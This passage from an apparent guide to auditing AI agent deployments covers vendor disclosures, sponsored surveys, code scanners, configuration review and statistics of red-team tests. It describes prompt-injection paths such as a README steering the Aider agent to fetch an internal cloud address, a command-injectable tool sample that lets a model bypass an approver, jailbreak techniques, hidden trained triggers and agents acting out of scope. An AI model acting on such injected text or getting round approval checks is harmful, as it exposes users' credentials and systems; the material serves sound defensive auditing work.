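These counts are uncertain because Chu coded the papers alone and does not claim that any cell count is accurate to better than one paper. Two of the three cells contain only one paper. The total of three cells also looks too low. Elsewhere the survey reports six papers, including published backdoor attacks, in the cell for dormant attacks on the model itself, and the grid shows no defence there either. Yet the survey recommends controls against such backdoors, including verified model files and audits of fine-tuning, so the label "no defence" depends partly on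 how Chu sorted the literature.

The search also left out most vendor advisories and security conference talks, so companies may be running defences missing from the grid. A filled cell means only that someone claims coverage. Human review is the only defence listed for attacks that enter through tools and cause harm in a later session, and Chu notes it scales poorly.

None of the 10 agent-security benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that last beyond a single session. Their scores therefore can't support a vendor's claim to stop slow memory poisoning, and the auditor should ask for the vendor's own test.

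*MCP-DPT* (2026) reports a similar exercise for MCP defences, giving the share of attacks that each product could "reasonably detect, block, or constrain". A product called ToolHive scores 100% for attacks on tool registries, while every product but one scores 0% for attacks at the network layer. These percentages are judgments about capability rather than measurements, and controls that researchers have classified from documentation can perform differently when tested. The zeros are more useful to an auditor than the 100%, because a product with no function at the network layer will not gain one in deployment.

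### What developers disclose

When a vendor builds and hosts an agent, public documentation may be most of what the customer can get. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects what developers had published about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. It records 45 items of information for each agent, without any testing. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but gave substantive comments on only four agents.

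Eight of the 45 items concern safety, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these (56%), compared with about 8% of the other entries, so developers document what their products do much more fully than how they keep them safe. Public documents described sandboxing or a virtual machine for 9 agents and a way to pause or stop the agent for 20. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* adds that only 4 of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it.

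Products for building business agents had the largest gaps, with 66% of safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Many of these platforms leave customers to set up optional guardrails, so even complete documentation would only describe what a customer could switch on. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. HubSpot also reports that an outside firm carried out penetration testing, but it hasn't published the method or results, so an auditor can record that a test took place but not what it covered.

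The Index uses "None found" when the researchers found no public information about a feature, and "None" when they confirmed that the feature was absent. An auditor should keep the same distinction. A company may have a sandbox that it has never described in public, so "None found" is a reason to ask the company about the feature.

Full disclosure doesn't guarantee that an agent's controls work, either. Claude Code was the only agent with information for all eight safety items, and it is also the agent whose stop tool left the process running in the tests by Li and colleagues. Those tests used a later version, and stopping a task is different from publishing a safety evaluation. But a buyer who ranked products by openness would not have learned about that fault.

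Figures also change as other writers repeat them. Chu credits Staufer and colleagues with finding that fewer than 20% of surveyed enterprise deployments monitor behaviour across sessions. This claim does not fit the Index, which examined public documents about products and surveyed no deployments. An auditor should trace such a number to its original source before relying on it.

### What organisations report about themselves

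Surveys cover actual deployments, but they rely on answers from the people responsible for them. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Its summary states that 70% of organisations "let agents act without human sign-off" and that only 49% can audit every agent action. But those 70% of respondents said only that AI now decides and does things in their organisation that a person would have had to approve a year earlier. That includes companies that stopped reviewing draft replies to customers as well as companies that let an agent change their production systems unsupervised.

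The published results also do not show how many organisations fall into both groups. If 70% have delegated decisions and 51% cannot audit every action, the overlap is between 21% and 51% of organisations. Even 21% would be a lot of unaudited delegation, but it is much less striking than the two headline figures.

Small changes in wording have large effects on survey results. In the same survey, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, so at least 35% of respondents claimed visibility but could not audit every action. According to a release carried by the news agency AAP, about research presented at a conference of the data-recovery company Rubrik, two-thirds of organisations lack visibility into their agents. That is hard to reconcile with the 84% figure unless "visibility" meant different things in the two surveys.

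Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports on a survey by the analyst firm EMA of 202 IT and security leaders. Their organisations had at least 1,000 employees and were deploying or evaluating agents. According to the release, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, while 33% practised least privilege, which means giving agents only the access their tasks require. At least 61% were therefore confident without practising it.

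Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports the first figure as the share who were "at least somewhat confident", a weaker claim than the release suggests. Cequence also claims in its headline that only 33% "actually enforce" least privilege, which implies that someone checked. Both figures come from the same questionnaire, and an inspection of real permissions might find fewer than 33%. The sample is also small. Even if the 202 respondents were a random sample, sampling error alone would give a range of about 26% to 39%.

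Mascellino also reports that just over 46% of respondents could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the past 30 days. While 32% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, another 55% needed hours and manual work, which is too slow to stop a leak.

Splunk, a Cisco-owned maker of monitoring software, surveyed people closer to the systems. Of its 2,050 respondents in IT operations and engineering, 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring (Palmer, 2026, *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*). An alert that nobody owns is unlikely to reach "acted on" on the scale for signals. Palmer also reports that 85% considered visibility into hallucinations important and 58% could monitor for them effectively. Hallucinations are false output, and an organisation could monitor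 for them well without noticing an agent that sends accurate data to the wrong place.

### Who pays for the surveys

Five vendors sponsored research, and each found a shortage of what it sells. Illumio, which sells software for dividing networks into isolated segments, published the 70% survey (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*) and found that companies do too little to limit what AI can reach. Cequence, which sells protection for applications and agents, found weak authorisation, and Splunk found weak monitoring. The research behind Rubrik's conference found that only 30% of organisations had robust, tested means of reversing an agent's harmful actions. In a survey commissioned by Aembit, which sells identity management for software, 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity (ITPro, *Over two-thirds of workers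 can't identify actions taken by AI agents*).

Respondents may still answer honestly, but the sponsor chooses the subject, the questions and the headline, and has little reason to publish a survey showing that customers are well protected. A sponsor can also use an unwelcome answer to support its argument. Only 27% of Illumio's respondents said that the most advanced AI had made network segmentation more important, and Lagonsin describes this as part of the "disconnect" on which the company bases its case. The problem remains when a non-profit runs a survey that a company pays for, as the Cloud Security Alliance did for Aembit.

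The sponsors have an interest in finding too few controls, but the choice of respondents may bias the figures the other way. Backslash Security's *2026 SANS AI Survey*, a vendor's summary of research by the training organisation SANS, reports that 50% of leaders said their organisation had a formal AI risk programme, against 36% of practitioners answering the same question. Illumio and EMA both surveyed decision-makers or leaders, so if the same difference holds there, their figures overstate how many controls exist. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the percentages are poor estimates of how common any control is, though they are better evidence that many organisations admit to not having one.

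### Recording a claim

Documents and surveys can show that someone claims a mitigation is in place or admits there is none, but not that the mitigation operates in the deployment under audit. The audit record should therefore give the claim, its author, the product version and date, and the check that would confirm the claim.

A vendor's admission that a control is missing deserves more weight than a claim that one is in place, because the vendor has little reason to invent a gap. OpenClaw's developers document that its sandbox is off by default, which is good grounds for treating the credential theft as reachable until someone shows that the setting has changed. If a vendor doesn't mention a control at all, that is weaker evidence than either, and the audit should record the control as "unknown".

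An auditor cannot answer any of the three questions for a particular organisation from survey percentages, but some of the survey questions are useful as audit requests. The auditor can pick one agent and ask for a complete record of its last 30 days. Given the gap that SANS found, the auditor can also ask a manager and an engineer separately whether a control exists, and inspect first any control on which their answers differ. SANS also found that 47% of organisations trust vendors to manage their own AI risk without auditing them, so the manager and the engineer may often both be repeating the vendor's documentation.

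## What code and configuration can show

An auditor who can read an agent's code and settings does not have to rely on the vendor's description of them. The code is usually too long to read by hand, so the auditor starts with static analysis, using a program that examines the code without running it. This can reveal a dangerous path through the code, but whether that path is open in a particular deployment often depends on settings kept elsewhere.

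### Following data to a dangerous operation

Taint tracking is a form of static analysis that follows untrusted data through a program. The tracker marks a value as tainted at its source, the point where an outsider may influence it, and traces it through assignments and function calls. It raises an alert if the value reaches a sink (a dangerous operation) without passing through a sanitizer (code that makes the value safe). *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to MCP servers. The sources are each tool's parameters, and the sinks are functions that run shell commands, fetch web addresses or open files.

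This short Python tool counts the lines in a file:

```python
@tool
def count_lines(path):
    return subprocess.run("wc -l " + path, shell=True)
```

The first line makes the function available to the model, which chooses the value of `path`. The last line joins that value to a command and passes the result to the shell. Semicolons separate shell commands, so a `path` that contains one can add any second command. The tracker marks `path` as tainted, finds that it reaches `subprocess.run` unchanged, and flags a possible command injection.

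Whether a shell call is dangerous can depend on the code around it. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) compares three tools that contain an identical shell call. One passes the model's input straight to the call, another overwrites the input with a fixed value first, and the last uses an allowlist to restrict the input. A scanner that only searched for the call would report all three alike.

How the agent is deployed can also clear the flag without a code change. If the harness does not offer `count_lines` to the model and nothing else calls it, the model cannot trigger the flaw. The auditor can record the flaw as unreachable, with the running agent's tool list as evidence. A container without credentials or an outgoing connection would not clear the flag, because the injected command would still run.

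Suppose instead that the agent also has a general shell tool. If that tool requires approval and `count_lines` does not, the flaw in `count_lines` lets the model bypass the approver. If the shell tool needs no approval, the flaw seems to add nothing, since the model can already run any command. Sun and colleagues leave out tools whose purpose is to run commands. That makes sense in a search for bugs, because these tools are working as intended, but an audit has to include them because they can do the same damage.

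Taint tracking can't follow data through an agent's model, because no line of code shows how text in a GitHub issue influences the model's next tool call. Sun and colleagues get around this by treating every tool parameter as tainted, so an alert does not establish that an outsider could get the model to produce the harmful value. Predicting from the code what the model will pass on is hard. In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), one baseline was GPT-5.5, given the source code, the prompt template, the model's output and the sink, and asked whether content from the prompt would reach the sink. It caught 39% of the cases where the content did, and 69% of its positive answers were right.

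### A scanner built for agents

General-purpose scanners have rules for shell injection, but they mostly lack rules for which functions a model can call or what an MCP configuration file permits. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, describe an open-source scanner that covers four areas:

- Python code, with taint tracking and a check for user input inserted into system prompts
- credentials left in files, such as API keys and database passwords
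- MCP configuration, including overly broad file access, unverified servers, and missing sandboxes or authentication
- privileges, such as a background process with administrator rights

Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 known vulnerabilities in a test set of 22 samples. It also raised 6 false alarms, all from its rules for MCP configuration. Semgrep and Bandit, two widely used general-purpose scanners, found 10 and 11 of the vulnerabilities, respectively, with no false alarms.

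Much of that gap comes from the choice of test cases. Ten of the vulnerabilities were in MCP configuration and 12 were exposed credentials, and Semgrep found only 1 of these 22, compared with 9 of the other 20. An organisation that already runs a separate scanner for leaked credentials would therefore gain less than the overall gap. The same researchers built both the scanner and the benchmark, so the scanner would probably find a smaller share than 40 out of 42 in unfamiliar code.

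Agent Audit gives each alert a confidence score and hides those below 0.30 as likely false alarms. A finding inside a tool function starts at 0.90. If the scanner detects a sanitizer, it multiplies the score by 0.20, which would lower the alert on `count_lines` to 0.18 and hide it. That reduction is reasonable for a function that quotes the file name so the shell cannot read it as a command, but the scanner applies the same reduction for `isinstance`, which only checks a value's type. On these figures, a developer who added a check that `path` is text would hide the alert without fixing the vulnerability. An auditor should also review the hidden alerts, at least for tools that reach a shell or a database.

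The taint tracking also works only within a single function. If `count_lines` passed its input to a helper that ran the command, the scanner would not connect the input to the command. The scanner checks JavaScript and TypeScript code only by matching text patterns, which is a serious limitation because OpenClaw is written largely in those languages.

### The 617 findings

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Agent Audit raised 617 findings in six prominent open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% of the findings were for tool misuse, meaning tool functions that accept input from the model without validating it.

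These are scanner alerts, not confirmed vulnerabilities. The critical rating describes how severe a flaw would be if it were real, and a separate confidence score estimates whether it is real. Only 134 findings reached the top confidence tier, so at least 135 of the 269 critical ones fell below it. Some of the six projects, such as SWE-agent and CodeAct, are designed to run code that a model writes, so a function in them that passes model output to an interpreter may be working as intended.

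Nian and colleagues, who include Agent Audit's developers, treat the total as a sign that public agent code lacks basic security, and they acknowledge that their evidence comes from their own tools. The scan is a good reason to check how any agent's tools validate their input, but a poor estimate of how many vulnerabilities exist. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Agent Audit found no validated vulnerabilities in a later comparison on Langflow, a platform for building agents.

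### Auditing the harness

The harness has its own vulnerabilities, some of which do not depend on the model doing anything wrong. In one case, OpenClaw inserted the working folder's name into the system prompt. A folder name can contain line breaks and invisible characters, so whoever named the folder could write instructions to the agent. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ClawAudit, a set of rules for finding such flaws in OpenClaw's source code.

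They started from the six STRIDE threats and a diagram of how data flows through OpenClaw. The diagram has three main trust boundaries: where user input enters, where the agent hands work to its tools, and where it contacts the network. At each boundary they asked what data an attacker could control, what privileged operation followed, and which component stood between the two. This produced five categories:

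| STRIDE threat | ClawAudit category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Prompt handling | Untrusted text enters the agent's memory |
| Tampering | Tool and skill execution | A model's output becomes part of a shell command |
| Elevation of privilege | Permission and isolation | A tool runs without a sandbox |
| Information disclosure | Network and communication | A password appears in an error message |
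| Spoofing | Authentication and authorisation | The agent accepts a request without checking who sent it |

Tampering has two rows, one for the prompt and one for the tools, because different components protect them and a rule written for one would miss flaws in the other.

ClawAudit leaves out the other two STRIDE threats, denial of service and repudiation. Denial of service usually appears as exhausted memory or processing time, which only a running system can show, but the researchers kept cases with a visible cause in the code, such as a missing size limit. They excluded repudiation because it concerns the integrity of logs, which they considered separate from the flaws they were looking for. An auditor still has to check the integrity of those logs, because detecting threats depends on them. A ClawAudit scan with no alerts would be no evidence that OpenClaw's records are complete or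 that the agent cannot alter them.

The ClawAudit rules were written from 229 security advisories, which are public notices of vulnerabilities, published for OpenClaw before April 2026. They were then tested once on the 217 advisories that followed. With its standard rules, Semgrep detected 21.7% of the later group, and CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis tool, detected 13.8%. Adding the ClawAudit rules raised detection to 66.8% for Semgrep and 75.1% for CodeQL. The gains were largest for flaws with a recognisable form in code, such as following a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) out of a permitted folder. Semgrep's standard rules found none of the 15 flaws of that type, and ClawAudit's rules found 13.

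The scoring was generous. An advisory counted as detected if a rule raised any alert, even an unrelated one, in any file that the fix changed. The benchmark also contained no safe code, so a rule that fired on nearly everything would have scored well.

The researchers then ran the rules on the whole OpenClaw repository of 16,433 code files. The Semgrep version raised 3,473 alerts and the CodeQL version 3,756. One reviewer examined 25 from each, and only 3 in each sample (12%) matched the flaw that the rule described. A match does not mean that the flaw is exploitable. The sample was spread across the rules, and the rules with the most alerts produced no matches, so the share among all alerts may be lower. At five minutes each, the Semgrep alerts alone would take about 290 hours to check.

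Some flaws cannot be recognised from code alone. A list of forbidden network addresses that is missing an entry looks like a complete one, and ClawAudit detected at most half of these incomplete lists. A rule also cannot determine who should own a file or which strings are secret unless someone supplies the organisation's policy. An auditor has to compare the code with that policy by hand.

### Sorting real flaws from false alarms

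Static analysis can achieve a much higher success rate than 12%. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes an analyser for MCP tools that raised 150 alerts on 100 sampled servers, and manual checks confirmed 124 of the alerts (83%). ClawAudit's rules are designed to miss as little as possible, which accounts for many of its false alarms, and a typical MCP server is also much smaller than OpenClaw. Before relying on a scanner, an auditor should ask for its false-alarm rate on code of similar size and type.

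Even a correct alert may describe behaviour that the system already controls. Cui's analyser listed 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 agent repositories. In a separate check, Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was awaiting further investigation. The other 20 did not qualify as vulnerabilities because of safeguards or limits on their use.

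Teams increasingly use other agents to sort scanner alerts. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) describes a workflow in which a manager agent assigns specialist agents to investigate the code behind each Semgrep or Bandit alert. This could save many hours, but the hard cases still need a person. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent configuration files, used a model to judge disputed alerts and compared its verdicts with a human reviewer's. The two agreed in 71% of 157 cases. Adjusted for chance, their agreement was 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewer was one of the researchers, so the human verdicts are not a perfect standard either. An auditor who uses agents to sort alerts should at least recheck a sample of those the agents dismiss.

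### Reading the configuration

Source code rarely contains the facts that decide whether a flaw matters. Cui's analyser recovered no explicit information about the privileges under which any of its 23,866 operations would run. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of internet-facing MCP servers, likewise notes that source code cannot reveal whether a live server enforces its access controls. The auditor has to get these facts from the deployment:

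| Setting | Where to read it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Token scopes | At the service that issued the token | Whether the token can write or delete, and where. The agent's own files often show only that a token exists. |
| Permission mode | The harness's settings on the running machine | Which actions run without approval, and which file takes priority if two disagree |
| Network rules | The container, firewall or proxy | Whether the rules also cover processes that a shell command starts |
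| Shared credentials | The password store and each agent's environment | Who else uses the credential. The service's logs may not tell the users apart, and revoking it cuts all of them off. |
| Running version | The running process and its installed packages | Whether they match what the auditor reviewed |

Configuration files often don't specify which version of an MCP server package to run. Kapner and colleagues examined 2,660 public agent setups, and among the 1,063 with MCP configuration, 24.5% named at least one server package without a version. The same file can then start different code after the package is updated. Agent Audit can connect to a running MCP server and list its current tools and their descriptions without calling the tools, so the auditor can compare them with the reviewed ones.

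Pinning the software version lets an auditor know which version is running, but somebody then has to install the security updates. OpenClaw published 602 advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, about 40 a week. A review of a version from a month earlier could easily miss flaws that are already public, or report flaws that have since been fixed.

Permission settings are easy to misread. In Claude Code, the `dontAsk` mode sounds permissive but denies any action that would need approval. The `bypassPermissions` mode has had no effect in project settings since version 2.1.257, so the same line in a file can have different effects on two machines. Kapner and colleagues' scanner wrongly treated blanket approval of the file-search command `find` as approval to run any program. `find` can start other programs, but Claude Code excludes that use from the approval. The program they wrote to check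 the scanner contained the same error, and correcting the error removed 62 findings.

Their study establishes what the files contain and checks the documented meaning of the settings. It does not test how any deployment behaves.

The same file can also have different effects in different products. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an identical skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full permissions in Claude Code, unless the user turns on its isolation modes. The format doesn't require a skill to declare the access it needs, so an auditor can't tell from the skill alone whether a sandbox is strict enough.

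Configuration scanners also raise false alarms when they look for combinations. Kapner and colleagues tested a rule that searched for a path from a credential to the network, similar to the credential theft in the OpenClaw example. It flagged six repositories. Five used a key in the ordinary way, with the service that issued it, and in the sixth the scanner mistook code that counts tokens for code that reads credentials. For each arrow on the graph, the auditor therefore needs evidence that sensitive data can travel along it, as well as that one component calls another.

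### What a clean scan leaves open

A scan can report no problems because some of its checks never finished. On the full OpenClaw repository, 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard security queries each failed to finish within four hours, including the main one for command injection. The auditor should keep a list of the completed checks with the results, and mark the areas that the unfinished checks would have covered as "unknown".

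Even a complete scan gives no evidence about the model's decisions. Suppose a tool for deleting databases checks the name it receives against a list of real databases and passes it on safely. The code has no flaw to report, but the agent can still choose the production database when the user meant the test copy. Likewise, an agent can use a correctly written payment tool to sign a contract nobody asked for.

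For accidents and overstepping, an inventory of what the agent can do is more useful than a list of alerts. Cui's analyser records sensitive operations whether or not they look vulnerable. The auditor can take such a list, remove the operations this deployment does not expose, and compare the rest with the agent's token scopes. The auditor can then consider what would happen if the agent used each remaining operation on the wrong object or at the wrong time.

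## What test attacks can show

A path on the graph leads to harm only if the model takes every step and no safeguard stops it. The auditor tests this by attacking a running copy of the deployment. Many paths fail at this point. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an existing static analyser reported 342 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source agents, and only 10 were real.

The test copy of the deployment should have the same model, harness version, tools, permission mode and network rules as the original. The auditor substitutes fake credentials and disposable data, and sends any stolen data to an address the auditor controls. The auditor leaves the safeguards on because, as Lv and colleagues point out, a guardrail may block a harmful output before it has any effect.

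The same model can be much easier to attack in one setting than in another. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports no successes in 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. An auditor therefore can't assume that the coding result holds for an agent that uses a graphical interface.

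### From a graph to a confirmed attack

AgentLens, which Lv and colleagues published in November 2026, automates most of this work for agents whose code is available. It starts by building a graph of the agent's components and the calls and data that pass between them. It then adds two kinds of information:

- Suspected weaknesses come from public vulnerability reports about similar components and from a coding agent that searches the source code with ten sets of instructions based on the OWASP Top 10.
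- Guardrails come from the prompts, settings, permission checks and approval steps. AgentLens attaches each one to the component it protects, with the rule it applies.

Next, the program searches for paths from every entry point that an attacker could control, such as an uploaded file, to every critical operation, such as a system command. It drops any path that is fully contained in another. If several paths share the same entry point, operation and weaknesses, it keeps only one.

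A priority score puts the remaining paths in order for an auditor who cannot test them all:

priority = 0.7 × (severity ÷ highest severity) − 0.3 × (length ÷ greatest length)

Severity is the sum of the scores for the weaknesses on the path, and length reflects how many components the path passes through. Suppose that an agent has these three paths:

| Path | Severity | Length | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
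| GitHub issue to shell | 8 | 4 | 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.44 |
| Uploaded document to database, through memory and a sub-agent | 10 | 10 | 0.7 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.40 |
| Web page to file reader | 3 | 2 | 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.15 |

The path to the shell is tested first, although the path to the database has more serious weaknesses, because the database path is longer and gives an attack more places to fail. Lv and colleagues chose the weights by trial and then tested every path, so nobody knows how well the score identifies the real vulnerabilities. The score also reflects the severity of the weaknesses without accounting for how much damage the final operation could do. An auditor with little time should probably test the paths to irreversible operations first, whatever their score.

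For each path, a language model writes a test input designed to get past that path's guardrails and places it in a realistic task of up to five turns. AgentLens runs the task and checks the result against conditions the researchers set in advance. Security experts then review each finding.

In one confirmed case, a project's README file presented an internal cloud address as the location of some documentation, and the task asked Aider, a coding agent, to fetch it. A request to such an address can return the machine's credentials. Aider asks the user to confirm before it fetches a page, but neither of the two functions that handled the address checked whether it was internal. A search for single flaws would have listed the two missing checks, but the test showed that together they let the request through even with the confirmation step on.

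The Aider test showed that Aider sent the request, but not that anyone could steal credentials this way. The tester also wrote the user's side of the conversation, including the instruction to fetch the address. In two of the 12 AgentLens findings with public vulnerability numbers, the harmful input came entirely from the user's own request. That matters on a shared server, where one user can harm another, but on a developer's own laptop it is closer to an accident. The auditor should therefore record who supplied each input and how far the attack got.

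### From 535 weaknesses to 44 vulnerabilities

Lv and colleagues ran AgentLens on five open-source coding agents, at an average of 40 minutes each:

| Agent | Components with suspected weaknesses | Paths tested | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 |

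The number of suspected weaknesses was a poor guide to the number of confirmed vulnerabilities. Goose had almost ten times as many suspected weaknesses as Roo-Code, mainly because its tools accept outside input with little checking, but it had only two more confirmed vulnerabilities. An organisation that compared the agents by scanner alerts would have thought Roo-Code far safer than it was.

The other 26 paths are not necessarily safe, because one test run can miss a vulnerability that another finds. When Lv and colleagues repeated the tests on Aider five times with the same graph, they confirmed seven vulnerabilities in some runs and eight in others.

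Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the five agents contain, so the researchers also tested AgentLens on 20 known flaws in one version of OpenClaw. It found 15 and raised no false alarms. With only 20 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The model behind AgentLens might have read about these flaws in its training data, but that probably doesn't explain much of the result, because the same model working alone found none in one run and two in each of two others.

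AgentLens also did better than two earlier tools, the code scanner Agent Audit and AgentFuzz, a testing program that Liu and colleagues built:

| Agent tested | AgentLens | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Aider | 8 | 0 | 3 |

On Langflow, Agent Audit's alerts included harmless dummy keys in test files. But Agent Audit did better than AgentFuzz on Aider, so running an agent is not always better than reading its code. AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single prompt can trigger, and many of Aider's vulnerabilities took several turns to reach. Lv and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and it covers only two agents.

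### How to read a failed test

AgentFuzz wrote 30 test messages for Aider, and none of them reached a dangerous operation. The attacks never got as far as Aider's defences, so this result doesn't show that those defences work.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MECHAUDIT-40*, keep such cases apart. They ran 40 kinds of attack against five open-weight models and recorded separately whether a prerequisite was unavailable, the attack could not be constructed, the model refused, the attack succeeded, or the system stopped working properly altogether. Their purpose was to avoid mistaking a fragile test for a robust model. They were testing models rather than deployments, so they had no category for a control that blocks an action. An auditor needs to add one:

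| Why the attack failed | Example | What it shows about the mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | The attack needs a note in memory, and the copy started with empty memory | Nothing. If the real deployment can never meet the condition, this supports "unreachable". |
| Broken test | The harness cut off the document before the hidden instructions | Nothing. Repair the test and run it again. |
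| Model refusal | The model read the instructions and declined to follow them | Nothing, because the control never had to act |
| Working control | The model made the forbidden call, and the proxy refused it and logged the refusal | It worked on this attempt |

Only a working control counts towards rating a mitigation as effective. Such cases may be a small share of all failures. AgentFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that tries many varied inputs to trigger faults. For each dangerous operation in an agent's code, it has a model write a request that should lead the agent there, measures how close the agent gets, and rewrites the request. In the 20 agents it tried 828 operations, for up to five minutes each, and confirmed 34 vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues then read the code behind 83 of the operations where it had found nothing:

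- In 78 cases, a user's prompt could not control what reached the operation.
- In 4 cases, a strict check protected the operation. One agent, for instance, let only certain numeric values through to a function that runs code.
- In 1 case, the operation was vulnerable and AgentFuzz had missed it.

Only 4 of the 83 failures were evidence of a working control. In one of the 83, AgentFuzz missed a vulnerable operation. If the same share holds for all 794 operations without a finding, it missed about 10 vulnerable ones, but with only one case to go on, the true number could be anywhere from almost none to about 50.

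A refusal is particularly weak evidence that an attack will fail, because different wording can reverse it. AgentFuzz uses harmless test inputs. When Liu and colleagues later replaced them with harmful ones, they had to use known techniques for getting around the model's instructions or safety training for 14 of the 34 vulnerabilities. All 14 attacks then worked. The auditor can test the control behind a refusing model by removing the model and using a script to send the forbidden call through the harness, as Li and colleagues did with the three command-line agents.

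Many attacks fail without the model refusing them. In Guo and colleagues' figures for one small model, Qwen3-4B, 20,810 valid attacks failed, and the model refused at most 2,887 of them. It may have ignored or misunderstood the rest. An attack that failed because the model misunderstood it could succeed once the organisation upgrades to a more capable model.

The auditor should also check that the copy can still do its ordinary work. If it can't, a failed attack is weak evidence that it is secure. When Guo and colleagues trained a hidden trigger into several models, GPT-OSS-20B fell to 50.8% accuracy on normal inputs, while three others stayed above 96%.

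The best protection against all these errors is a positive control, a case in which the attack should succeed. In an audit, that means running the same attack on the same copy with the mitigation switched off. If the upload succeeds with the proxy off and fails with it on, the proxy blocked it. If it fails both times, the auditor has learned nothing about the proxy.

Tests can also overcount successful attacks. *Agentic Security: A Systematization of Tools, Failure Modes, and Design Laws* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, describes a scoring program that reported many successful attacks on a model, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that simple pattern-matching scorers catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, such a scorer flags 45 of them and 285 of the failures,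 so about one in seven flagged attacks is a real success. An agent audit can often avoid this problem by checking what happened to the files, accounts and network instead of reading the reply.

### What no successes in 60 tries means

Suppose an attack has the same chance p of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of no successes in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5% and n is 60, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Sixty failures would be unusual at that rate but not extraordinary, so they don't rule out a true success rate of about 5%.

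The convention is to report the highest rate p that would still produce a clean result in n tests at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Tries without a success | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At the rate in the second column, an attacker who tried as many times as the auditor would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test in which no attack succeeded therefore gives little reassurance if attackers can try more often than the auditor did.

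Vendors' results also carry statistical uncertainty. The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, no attacks on browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as 2.3%. This result is much stronger than the one for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, but it is better described as showing near immunity than full immunity.

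The count must include only attempts that could have succeeded. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on agent harnesses, gives an example from a test of how often a checker accepted defective work. The paper reports no such errors among 271 items, but only 209 were defective. An earlier version divided by all 271 and reported an upper limit of 1.4%, when the data supported 1.8%. Likewise, if 20 of an auditor's 60 attacks never reached the model, the limit rises from 4.9% to 7.2%.

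Independence is harder to achieve because testers often write many prompts from a few templates, and results from the same template tend to agree (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*). A standard correction divides the number of tries by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With six templates, ten prompts from each and a correlation of 0.1, the 60 tries count as about 32 independent tries, and the limit is roughly 9%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model when the correlation is large.

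An expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has made one try by this standard. That campaign can still provide strong evidence. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Testers seldom report how often their attacks work on a system known to be vulnerable, and without that figure a failed campaign is hard to interpret.

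### What repeated attempts change

Agents can respond differently to the same input, so a single attempt can understate the risk. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured this effect. CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent does office tasks and encounters hidden instructions. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the percentages don't describe current models, but the comparison between one attempt and many is still useful.

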